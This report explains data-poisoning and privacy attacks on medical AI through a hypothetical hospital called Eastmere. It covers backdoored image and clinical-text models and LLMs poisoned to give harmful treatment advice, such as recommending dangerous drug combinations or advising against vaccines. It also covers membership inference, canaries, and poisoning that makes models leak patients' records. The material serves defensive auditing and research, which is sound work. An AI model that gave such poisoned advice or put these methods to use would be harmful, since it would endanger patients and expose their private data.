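This attack requires control of the prompt's training, so someone who can only add data to a hospital's archive could not carry it out. The likely attacker is a contractor who tunes the prompt for a hospital, or someone who posts a tuned prompt online. In the same setting, an older type of attack that uses a fixed patch, as in BadNets, had success rates from 15% to 100%, depending on the model and dataset. Changing models would not reliably remove the problem. A poisoned prompt and its noise pattern from MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, although those from BioMedCLIP were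 much less effective on MedCLIP.

### Clinical text

Researchers use "trigger" more loosely for language models, and some of the best-known medical results involve no backdoor in the sense used here. The death-prediction experiment in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* does involve one. Poisoning that turned deaths into survivals lowered the AUC only from 0.75 to 0.74.

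*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 breast-cancer study by Das, Tariq and colleagues, tested attacks on two versions of BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. One was the original, and the other was a version the researchers had fine-tuned on 65,000 Mayo Clinic notes with the identifiers removed. They tested the models with 44 questions about treatment and side effects, which they expanded to 1,936 question-answer pairs by using synonyms in the answers.

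Their "trigger word" is a word that the attacker wants in the model's answer, such as Mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea, a poisoned model named Mesna instead of loperamide and invented a plausible reason. The model was biased without needing a trigger in the input, so any doctor who asked the same question could get the same bad advice.

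Das and colleagues report that the chosen words appeared far more often in the poisoned models' answers. They also conclude that those answers scored almost the same as clean ones on standard quality measures. The coherence scores support this, at 0.56 for the clean fine-tuned model and 0.59 for the poisoned one. But word overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73, a difference visible to anyone who has the correct answers to compare.

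A larger study from 2025 also biased its models instead of giving them a backdoor. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, used 1,000 for fine-tuning and kept 200 for testing. The poisoned answers advised against the COVID-19 vaccine, recommended a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary scans. The table gives the share of test patients for whom two of the models made each recommendation:

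| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

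Some of this advice could do serious harm. The manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

Yang and colleagues introduce the subject by describing hidden triggers, but they don't plant any in their experiment. The bias applies to every patient, and a tester who asked about the vaccine 20 times would probably notice it. General medical exams don't detect it because they test other things. GPT-4o models fine-tuned only on poisoned answers scored about as well as their clean counterparts on most of nine comparisons across three public question sets. Two of the nine scores fell by more than sampling error readily explains, one from 67.7% to 61.2% and the other from 73.6% to 69.9%, so Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the differences "negligible".

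Even a test that asks a model directly about vaccines needs a comparison model, because a low recommendation rate alone would not prove tampering. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8% of the patients, fewer than the poisoned GPT-4o did.

This attack also differs from a backdoor in how much poison it needs. Bad advice became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Clean material on the same topic counteracts the poison, as it did with the false vaccine articles in The Pile.

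Rewording the input before giving it to the poisoned GPT-4o lowered the attack success rate by about 43 percentage points on average. The fine-tuning data had used one fixed question for each task, so the exact wording may have served partly as an accidental trigger.

### Whether a trigger would work in a hospital

A trigger has to survive any processing of the input before it reaches the model. Hospital software may resize or compress an image, for example, and *BAPLe++* partly tests whether triggers still work after such changes. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate was between 82% and 100% before any processing. Strong JPEG compression reduced it to between 45% and 88%, and blurring to between 52% and 91%. Some of the remaining successes would be ordinary errors, since a few of these models label only about 60% of clean X-rays correctly. Compression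 also reduced BioMedCLIP's accuracy on clean COVID-19 images from 84.1% to 73.8%. Routine processing may therefore weaken a trigger, but it isn't a reliable defence.

An attacker also has to avoid triggers that already appear in ordinary images. *StealthMark* (2026) studied this problem for developers who plant a harmless backdoor in their own model to prove ownership. Medical images often have black edges, patches of text and coloured areas left by the equipment. When the trigger was a black edge, more than 40% of clean images activated the backdoor. A malicious backdoor with such a common trigger would misdiagnose patients the attacker hadn't targeted, and the drop in accuracy on clean images would probably expose it.

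Someone then has to put the trigger into a particular patient's input. A technician could place a physical marker in an X-ray, or an intruder could alter the file on its way from the scanner. A trigger phrase is even easier to insert, because patients and referring doctors supply words that end up in the notes. Health-record triggers are the least practical, because nobody could type hundreds of small changes into a chart by hand, and a nurse could not create the right pattern of gaps across 48 hours without disturbing the patient's care. Those attacks need software between the record system and the model.

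A person with that much access might be able to fool the model without a backdoor by replacing a dying patient's blood pressure with a healthy reading, but the false reading would puzzle the doctor at the bedside. A backdoor makes the tampering harder to notice, since the shifts in the 2021 experiment were small enough to pass as ordinary measurements. This concealment matters most where staff act on the model's score without rereading the chart.

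### Why medical experiments report percentages

The medical experiments mostly poison 1% to 5% of the data, while the language-model result is a count of 250 documents. Converting the percentages to counts removes part of the difference, because medical research datasets are small enough that a few hundred examples make up a large share of them. In PneumoniaMNIST, 1% is 47 images and 5% is 235. Five percent of the 21,139 MIMIC-III patients is at most 1,057 records. The 2022 study used the same prediction task, so if its dataset was the same size, its 0.4% is at most 85 records.

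Weak triggers account for some of the rest, because they need more poisoned data to work. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested general models that handle both images and text. The image triggers that worked poorly at a 1% poison rate all had consistently high success rates at about 5%. The 2021 health-record trigger, which appeared only in fragments in each patient's record, needed several times as much poison as the trigger based on a pattern of gaps.

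These experiments can't test the claim by Abtahi and colleagues that only the number of poisoned images matters, not their percentage of the dataset. Each experiment kept its dataset the same size, so raising the percentage also raised the number. The 47 images that make up 1% of PneumoniaMNIST would be 0.0047% of Eastmere's archive, and the results don't show whether 47 would still be enough.

Whether the count holds as the archive grows probably depends on the trigger. Suppose 250 poison samples teach Eastmere's model that a certain mark means "normal", but a similar mark appears by chance in one of every hundred ordinary X-rays. In an archive with 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, about 10 would carry the similar mark and the correct label, so 96% of the marked collapsed-lung images would have the attacker's label. With 100,000 such X-rays, about 1,000 would carry the similar mark, and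 the attacker's share would fall to 20%. If the model couldn't tell the two marks apart, the attack would probably fail in the larger archive. If no similar mark ever appeared by chance, adding clean X-rays would not reduce the attacker's share.

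## Measuring what a model reveals without any tampering

If Eastmere's language model reproduces three lines of a real patient's note, an attacker may have caused the leak, but an unpoisoned model can do the same. Eastmere can recognize leakage caused by poisoning only if it knows how much an unpoisoned version of the same model leaks. Poisoning can raise the measures described here, so the hospital should first take them on a model it trusts and keep the results.

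The tests differ in what the tester starts with. Membership inference starts from a complete record. In a canary test, the tester plants a made-up secret before training and then checks how much easier the model makes it to guess. An extraction test starts from a few facts that an outsider might know about a patient and measures what else the model reveals.

### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's loss on the records it trains on, so the loss on those records tends to be a little lower than on new ones. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early membership tests applied one cutoff to all records and classified any record with a loss below it as training data. This works badly because some records are easier to classify than others. A classifier may have a low loss on a textbook-normal X-ray that it never trained on, and a high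 loss on an unusual X-ray from its training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set a separate standard for each record. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack has three steps:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some include the record and others don't.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the record. Fit one bell curve to the losses of models trained with it and another to the losses of models trained without it.
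3. Compute the target model's loss on the record, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target model trained on the record.

Testers usually convert the loss into a confidence score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the reference models score an unusual X-ray at 4 on average if they trained on it and at 1 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 each. Eastmere's classifier scores it at 3.5, which means 97% confidence. The ratio is e³, or about 20, so the X-ray was probably in the training data. For a textbook-normal X-ray, the two averages might be 6.1 and 6.0, with the same standard deviation. If Eastmere's classifier scores that one at 6.3, or 99.8% confidence, the ratio is only 1.03. A single cutoff for all X-rays would flag the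 normal one first because its score is higher, even though that score is almost no evidence that it was in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the full procedure is often impractical because it requires training too many reference models. Testers of language models therefore often use weaker attacks. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, a work in progress, Nemecek and Yun (2025) tried loss-based attacks and paraphrased inputs on a clinical question-answering model. They describe the leakage as "limited but measurable".

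Researchers disagree about how much a successful membership test matters. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that a successful test doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the training data had no identifiers, because the attacker must already know a lot about the patient. This is reasonable for a model trained on everyone who visited a hospital, but much less so for one trained only on cancer patients, because membership then reveals that the patient has had cancer.

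### Why average accuracy says little

The true-positive rate of a membership test is the share of training records it correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly identifies as training records. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, instead of average accuracy.

A test on a classifier of everyday photographs demonstrates the problem. The single-cutoff attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right in labeling images as absent from the training data. The attack could therefore show that an image was absent, but could not reliably show that one was present.

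Average accuracy can also hide a serious breach. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is always right about a known subset of 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, the same as a useless attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person.

The false-positive rate matters even more when few of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them were in the training data of a model for a rare disease:

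| | Test with higher accuracy | Test with lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy, counting both groups equally | 75% | 52.5% |
| Patients correctly identified | 600 | 50 |
| People wrongly identified | 9,900 | about 10 |
| Chance that an identified person was in the training data | 6% | 83% |

An insurer or blackmailer could do little with a list that is 94% wrong, but the less accurate test gives them a list of 50 real patients and about 10 mistakes.

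### Which patients are at risk

Most studies before 2026 reported one result for a whole dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured the risk to each patient instead. It used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records.

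For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 100 others. The researchers compared the confidence scores of the two groups and calculated an AUC for each record:

AUC = Φ((mean with − mean without) / √(variance with + variance without))

Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than one that wasn't. In the Eastmere example, the unusual X-ray has an AUC of 0.98 and the normal one 0.53. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the training data.

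Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly vulnerable patients in each of the seven datasets, some with near-perfect scores. The AUC for each dataset as a whole stayed close to 0.5, the value for guessing. These patients didn't show up in the whole-dataset results even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, so the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend doesn't fully solve the problem, and a hospital needs results for each patient.

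Taking the highest of several scores inflates the result slightly, because chance makes some scores too high. With 200 models, the standard error for a record with no real leakage is about 0.04. A patient with 20 images with no real leakage would score about 0.58 by chance alone, far below the scores of the most vulnerable patients.

Patients from small groups were often the most vulnerable. Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC to the whole dataset. In the emergency-department data, records of patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this top 1% than expected. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of patients with cancer 18%. In the mammography data, images with findings that suggested cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although those models learned only to grade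 breast density and never received the tumour findings. A likely reason is that a model can learn a common kind of image from thousands of examples but has to fit a rare one almost individually. However, group size had only a weak to moderate correlation with risk, so it explains only part of the pattern.

Larger models put more patients at risk. On the skin photographs, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer using 64-by-64-pixel images, and 1 in 10 with the same transformer design at 128 by 128 pixels. The last increase can't come from a larger network, so image detail probably matters too. Most of the study's other models used 64-by-64 images, so a hospital's full-resolution model could leak more.

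The larger skin models also made better diagnoses, so a developer would face a trade-off between diagnosis and privacy. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, the number of vulnerable patients also rose with model size, but the transformers diagnosed less well than the smaller networks, so a hospital would have gained nothing by accepting the extra risk.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with only part of a patient's record. Knolle and colleagues repeated the test on the emergency-department models using only age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores. The same happened with electrocardiograms when the attacker had only one of the 12 leads.

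To show that an outsider could attempt this, the team attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models with a newer method that needs only one or two reference models. They used a single downloaded one, and the calculations would run on an ordinary computer. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. But the training records and comparison records came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly picked up differences between the hospitals.

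A large hospital could run this kind of audit. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. They also found that differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a trained model, reduced the risk.

### Canaries and exposure

A membership test can't easily show whether a model memorized a particular detail, such as a phone number, because the tester rarely knows how easily someone could guess that detail without the model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) solved this in *The Secret Sharer* by planting canaries, which are made-up secrets, in training data to measure how much a model memorizes.

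Eastmere could write a sentence such as "The pharmacy code is ______" and fill the blank with a random six-digit number. It would add the sentence to a copy of its training notes and train a test model on them. Other canaries could appear ten or a hundred times, to show how repetition affects memorization. Eastmere would then compute the probability that the model gives to each of the million possible codes and rank them from most to least likely. Exposure measures how far the model helps someone guess the code, in bits:

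exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

If the true code ranks 1,000th of 1,000,000, its exposure is 19.93 − 9.97, or about 10 bits. Someone who worked down the model's list would find the code on guess 1,000, compared with an average of about 500,000 guesses without the model. At rank 1, the exposure would be 19.93 bits, the maximum.

An exposure above zero doesn't prove memorization. If a model hasn't memorized a code, the code's rank in the list is random. Half of such codes have an exposure above 1 bit, and one in a thousand reaches about 10 bits. A tester who plants 1,000 canaries should therefore expect one to reach about 10 bits even if the model memorized none of them.

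Ranking every candidate can take too long, so testers often estimate exposure from a random sample. If the model rates 10 of 10,000 random codes at least as likely as the true one, the estimated exposure is −log₂(10/10,000), or about 10 bits. If it rates none of them that likely, testers can fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate.

A high exposure also doesn't mean that the model will write the secret unprompted. In one of the 2018 experiments, the planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, but a user who typed the start of the sentence would not have obtained it, because the number began with 2 and the model's most likely next digit was 0. An attacker who ranked complete nine-digit numbers would have found it at the top of the list.

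Memorization varied greatly between the experiments. A small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared four times. For Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system, the team planted canaries up to 10,000 times among more than a billion word sequences, and exposure reached only about 10 bits. Canaries that appeared very rarely showed no sign of memorization. Training settings could also make exposure differ widely between two models with nearly the same accuracy, so Eastmere should train its test model exactly as it plans to train the real one. It can't rely on stopping training early to prevent memorization, which began well before the models started to overfit.

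In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to structured health records. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients to predict the next event in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Nothing in the history could predict the label, so a model that recovered it must have memorized something about that patient.

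With only two possible labels, exposure can't exceed 1 bit, so the team measured recovery across all patients. The AUC rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the point where the model predicted new patients best, but it stayed at about 0.5 on patients outside the training data. The model had therefore memorized a little, but it showed almost no sign of strong memorization of individual patients. It gave a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one patient, and to the wrong label for one other.

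A weak result like this could also mean the test doesn't work. To rule that out, Stibbe and colleagues trained another model on data from just 1,000 patients until it overfitted, and the test recovered the labels almost perfectly. Eastmere should include a similar check before it treats a low canary result as reassuring.

### Prompting with what an outsider might know

Canaries measure a model's tendency to memorize, but not what an attacker could learn about a real patient. Ronaghi and colleagues tested this on their family-practice model by prompting it with increasing amounts of information about a patient. They checked each note it wrote for text copied from the patient's records and for six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV and abortion.

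A model might guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having memorized anything. For each diagnosis, the researchers therefore assembled 400 patients in four groups of 100, with and without the diagnosis and inside and outside the training data. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. If the model does better on patients in the training data, the difference is a measure of leakage:

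| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in the training data | Difference from patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | +0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | +0.22 |

Ordinary appointment details made the greatest difference. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's records, and those notes copied from 2.8 different visits on average. An appointment reminder for one visit could therefore expose text from several others.

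The AUC for single diagnoses also drops when the model is tested on patients outside the training data. For abortion, it drops from 0.91 to about 0.62, so the model could partly infer an abortion from the prompt. For HIV, it drops from 0.82 to about 0.5, which is chance level, so almost all of the model's success came from the training records.

These AUCs cover only the notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which were 62 of 200 for HIV. At this level of knowledge, the model was right whenever it attributed HIV to a patient. However, nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of the patients in the training data. Among ordinary patients, even a low false-positive rate could produce more false claims than true ones.

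Ronaghi and colleagues designed the experiment to show how bad leakage could get. They trained the model only on notes from patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, and they tested it without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They made three passes over the notes, although the model's loss on new patients was lowest after the first pass and rose with each of the next two. A model stopped after the first pass might have leaked less, but the results cover only the model trained for all three.

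Stibbe and colleagues found much less leakage, and several differences between the models could explain this. Their model had about 50 million parameters, while the clinical-notes model had 9 billion. Structured records also contain no doctors' names or passages copied from visit to visit, and the team's software had removed the original dates. A hospital that measures little leakage from its structured-data model therefore can't assume the same of the model that drafts its discharge summaries.

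### What to count as a leak

A tester who counted every copied token as a disclosure would greatly overstate the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues counted a token as memorized if it was part of a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's notes. When they prompted the model with appointment details, 36% of the memorized tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have. In the section that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. Of the memorized passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

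The attacker also didn't learn more when the model copied more. When the researchers added the reason for the visit and the doctor's account of the illness to the prompt, the average generated note was 85.6% copied text, the highest share at any level of prompt detail. But the average AUC for the six diagnoses was 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 with appointment details alone. Counting copied text can also miss disclosures, because a model can reveal a diagnosis by paraphrasing it or naming a drug that treats it.

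A more useful measure is the number of patients about whom the model reveals a true and sensitive fact, but someone has to check the results. Ronaghi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for diagnoses in the generated notes. A human reviewer checked a sample of 300 notes and rejected 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive findings, mostly ones that relied on symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 findings of that kind and reversed 890, which kept the study from reporting hundreds of false leaks.

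A model can state a correct fact about a patient without having memorized it, so a test for leakage needs a comparison with patients outside the training data. For each of 300 patients with depression, Stibbe and colleagues prompted their model with the start of the patient's history, just long enough to identify that patient. At the point where the model performed best, it produced a depression diagnosis in 982 of 6,000 attempts. It produced the diagnosis 1,010 times for patients whose records it had never trained on. The test therefore found no leakage, though the short prompts may have been too weak to bring out what the model had memorized.

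Eastmere should therefore set aside a group of comparable patients before training, since it can't remove their records from the model afterwards. Suppose its trusted model reveals a sensitive diagnosis for 30 of 1,000 patients in the training data and 28 of 1,000 outside it. A year later, an updated model reveals one for 75 of 1,000 in the training data and 29 of 1,000 outside it. The excess has risen from 2 patients to 46, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. But a larger model, more training passes or more copied notes could have the same effect as poisoning. Eastmere could check for this by training the updated design, with the same settings, on trusted records that contain a similar amount of copied text. If that model's excess is again about 46, the design or the settings are the likelier cause. If it falls back to about 2, the hospital should examine the records added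 during the year.

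## How poisoned records expose another patient's data

Someone who can add records to a model's training data can make the finished model reveal more about records that other people supplied. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on photographs, tables of personal data and text. The attacker adds data once, before training, and afterwards only queries the model. The attack uses no trigger and doesn't require access to the training code.

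### Making one record matter more

An attacker can improve a membership test by adding poisoned records that make the model's behavior depend more strongly on whether it trained on a given record.

Suppose Eastmere and an outside clinic train a classifier together on X-rays of cancer patients. Someone at the clinic has an old X-ray of a colleague, correctly labelled "normal", and wants to know whether Eastmere's share of the data contains it. If it does, the colleague has had cancer. Adding several correctly labelled copies of the X-ray to the training data would make this harder to find out, because the model would memorize the X-ray and be confident about it whether or not Eastmere had also supplied it.

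Tramèr and colleagues explain what works better with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and labels a new one by a majority vote of the k most similar. Let k be 5. The attacker adds two copies of the X-ray labelled "normal", two labelled "collapsed lung", and one almost identical image, also labelled "collapsed lung". After training, the attacker submits the X-ray and reads the answer:

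| Did Eastmere supply the X-ray? | Votes for "normal" | Votes for "collapsed lung" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3: two copies and Eastmere's record | 2: two copies | Normal |
| No | 2: two copies | 3: two copies and the near-copy | Collapsed lung |

If Eastmere supplied the X-ray, its record matches exactly, so it replaces the near-copy as the fifth vote and breaks the tie. The answer therefore reveals with certainty whether the record was in the training data, provided that no other training image is as similar to the X-ray as the near-copy is.

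One record rarely decides a neural network's answer outright, because the network doesn't take votes and chance affects its training. Tramèr and colleagues found they could still get a strong effect by adding copies of the target record with a wrong label. A simplified calculation shows why. If a network fits its training data exactly, the probability it gives a label equals the share of identical images with that label. With eight copies labelled "collapsed lung", the network would give "normal" a probability of 1/9, or 11%, if Eastmere had supplied the correctly labelled X-ray, and 0% if it hadn't. With eight correctly labelled copies, the probability would be 100% in both cases.

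Real networks behaved much like this. Without poison, networks that had trained on one ship photograph gave its correct label a probability of 99.99% to 100%, and networks that hadn't gave it 99.98% to 100%. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% and 0% to 2.4% respectively, so any probability above 2.4% indicated that the photograph had been in the training data.

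### Membership tests on poisoned classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They picked 250 images at random as targets, added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each, and trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the original collection plus the mislabelled copies. They then ran the Likelihood Ratio Attack on each network, using the others as reference models.

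At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 7% of the target images in the training data without poisoning, and 59% when eight mislabelled copies of each target were added. On a similar collection with 100 classes, poisoning raised the share identified from 22% to 69%.

Suppose the person at the clinic starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the colleague's X-ray is in Eastmere's data. Without poisoning, the test would detect the X-ray only 7% of the time if it is there, and a positive result would raise the chance to 41%. With eight poison samples, the test would detect it 59% of the time, and a positive result would raise the chance to 86%.

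Poisoning did the most harm to the images that had been safest. The researchers took the 5% of images that were hardest to detect without poison and retested them on new networks. Four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. For the 5% that were easiest to detect, the rate was already 73% and poisoning changed it little. A hospital that measures each patient's risk on a clean model, as Knolle and colleagues did, therefore can't assume that patients with low scores would stay safe if someone poisoned the data.

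Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. It puts the model's confidence on roughly the same scale for every target, so a single cutoff works almost as well as 128 reference models. With 16 mislabelled copies, the single-cutoff test detected 43% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.1% without poison. An attacker could therefore identify many members without training any reference models.

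The attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the target. With only a similar-looking image, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. However, this result comes from everyday photographs. With X-rays, the attack might not single out the right person, because two X-rays of the same patient may differ too much or X-rays of different patients may look too alike.

Attacking all 250 targets together took up to 4,000 mislabelled images and reduced accuracy from 92% to 88%, which a developer might notice. An attack on one patient would add about eight records, too few to visibly affect accuracy. A leakage test on other patients wouldn't detect it either, because the membership attack did no better than before on images the researchers hadn't targeted. The comparison of Eastmere's trusted and updated models would probably miss such an attack unless the targeted patient was in the test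 sample.

Eight records are also far fewer than the 250 at which a hospital might require a second person's review. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poison, and anyone who could search the combined data could easily find several identical X-rays with conflicting labels.

### Two hospitals that can't see each other's data

Sometimes nobody can search the combined data. For example, two hospitals could train a shared model through secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that hides each hospital's records from the other. The method guarantees that neither hospital learns more than the finished model reveals, but it doesn't limit how much the model reveals. A dishonest hospital can follow every step of the procedure and still make the model reveal more about the other hospital's patients by contributing poisoned records.

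Tramèr and colleagues simulated this by giving each of two parties 12,500 photographs. The dishonest party labeled all its photographs as the same class, which turned the other party's photographs from the remaining classes into outliers. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack detected 16% of the honest party's photographs, up from 9% without poisoning. When the attack detected half of the honest party's photographs, poisoning reduced its false-positive rate from 24% to 3%.

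The increase at 0.1% is much smaller than in the targeted attack, but it applies to all of the other party's records, and the attacker doesn't have to choose targets in advance. The drawback is that half of the training data is useless. The finished model would probably give the attacker's chosen label too often, so measuring accuracy separately for each label might reveal the problem even when the hospitals can't inspect each other's records.

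### Inferring a missing field

Membership matters less to an attacker who already knows that someone was a patient and wants to learn something else about them. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a patient's record and uses the model to work out a missing field, such as an HIV result.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on demographic records of 48,842 people, with a small neural network that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew everything about a target except gender and added mislabelled copies of both possible versions of the record. The version actually in the training data then noticeably affected the model's loss. With 16 copies, the share of women the attack correctly identified rose from 1% to 30%, at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

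Some fields in a record predict others, so the researchers also trained a program to guess gender from the other fields without using the attacked model. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than this program, so it gave the attacker nothing beyond ordinary statistics. The attack did better than the program once there were at least four poisoned copies. Of the team's experiments, this one is the closest to a table of patient measurements, although the missing field had only two possible values and the table contained no medical data.

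### Why an ordinary backdoor doesn't help

Mislabelled copies make a model less accurate, whereas a backdoor leaves its clean accuracy almost unchanged. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested whether an attacker could use a backdoor to get the extra leakage without the loss of accuracy. They again used CIFAR-10 and 250 target images, but some of their models had backdoors, planted by adding triggered copies of the targets. They then guessed which images had been in the training data. The ranges in the table cover different amounts of poison:

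| Training data | Clean accuracy | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.9% | 58.3% |
| BadNets backdoor | about 91% | 53.7–56.7% |
| Mislabelled copies, as in *Truth Serum* | 84.7–85.9% | 86.1–95.1% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the backdoored models leaked slightly less than the clean one. A second type of backdoor, designed to resemble clean data inside the network, lowered the figure to about 51%. Goto and colleagues also tried two types with nearly invisible triggers, but those results are weak evidence because the backdoors often failed and the models classified clean images poorly.

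This happens because the two attacks affect the model's answers to different inputs. In the earlier X-ray example, the poison raised the weight w, which has no effect on an image without the mark. The model learns to respond to the trigger but still treats the target's own image as a normal member of its class. Mislabelled copies are identical to the target's image, so the model's answer for that image depends heavily on whether the correctly labelled original was also in the training data. Goto and colleagues found that, inside the networks, the targets looked like outliers after mislabelling but blended in with other training images after a backdoor attack.

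A hospital has to test for backdoors and leakage separately. A model with an ordinary backdoor may leak no more than a clean one, and a scan for triggers would find nothing in a model poisoned with mislabelled copies. The study covered only backdoors designed to cause misclassification, not to reveal records.

### Secrets in clinical text

Sentences in a language model's training data have no labels to change, but the attacker can apply the same principle by adding sentences that repeat the words before a secret and continue them with something else. The model learns to predict the false continuation, so the true secret produces a larger prediction error and has more influence on the model during training.

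Tramèr and colleagues planted random six-digit numbers in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They ranked all million possible numbers by how likely each model rated them, adjusted with reference models. Without poison, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number. With 64 poisoned sentences, the median fell to 230. Converted to exposure, this is

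- without poison: log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(9,018) = 19.9 − 13.1 = 6.8 bits
- with poison: log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(230) = 19.9 − 7.8 = 12.1 bits

Poisoning therefore raised the median exposure by about 5.3 bits. The average exposure rose from 7.4 to 11.4 bits.

To reduce the number of guesses to 230, the attacker also had to choose the text just before the secret. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that someone could do this by writing the template in which people enter their details, or by sending the victim a message just before the victim types the secret. In a hospital, the template might come from a software supplier. When the attacker knew the preceding text but couldn't choose it, 64 poisoned sentences raised the average exposure only to 9.2 bits. The poison helped only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens of that text, or about six words.

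Poisoning can also lead a hospital to misjudge its canary tests. Tramèr and colleagues warn that canaries resembling ordinary records may understate the worst leakage, because a few poison samples can make an ordinary record as vulnerable as an outlier. To account for this, Eastmere could also plant some canaries in unusual contexts, such as a passage of computer code, where a model tends to memorize them more.

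### Teaching a model to memorize

In *Truth Serum*, the attacker has to know the target's record or the words around the secret. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement with an attack called neural phishing. The attacker needs to know only roughly what the text will look like, for example that a short biography will come before an identity number. The attacker adds invented examples of such text, which train the model to memorize numbers in that context. When an organization later fine-tunes the model on private data, the model memorizes the real number too. The attacker then prompts it with similar text to extract the number.

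The team tested this on Pythia, a set of openly available language models, using versions with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In most experiments they fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model on emails from the energy company Enron, to which they had added a made-up 12-digit secret. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model produced every digit, and calculated each success rate from at least 100 training runs.

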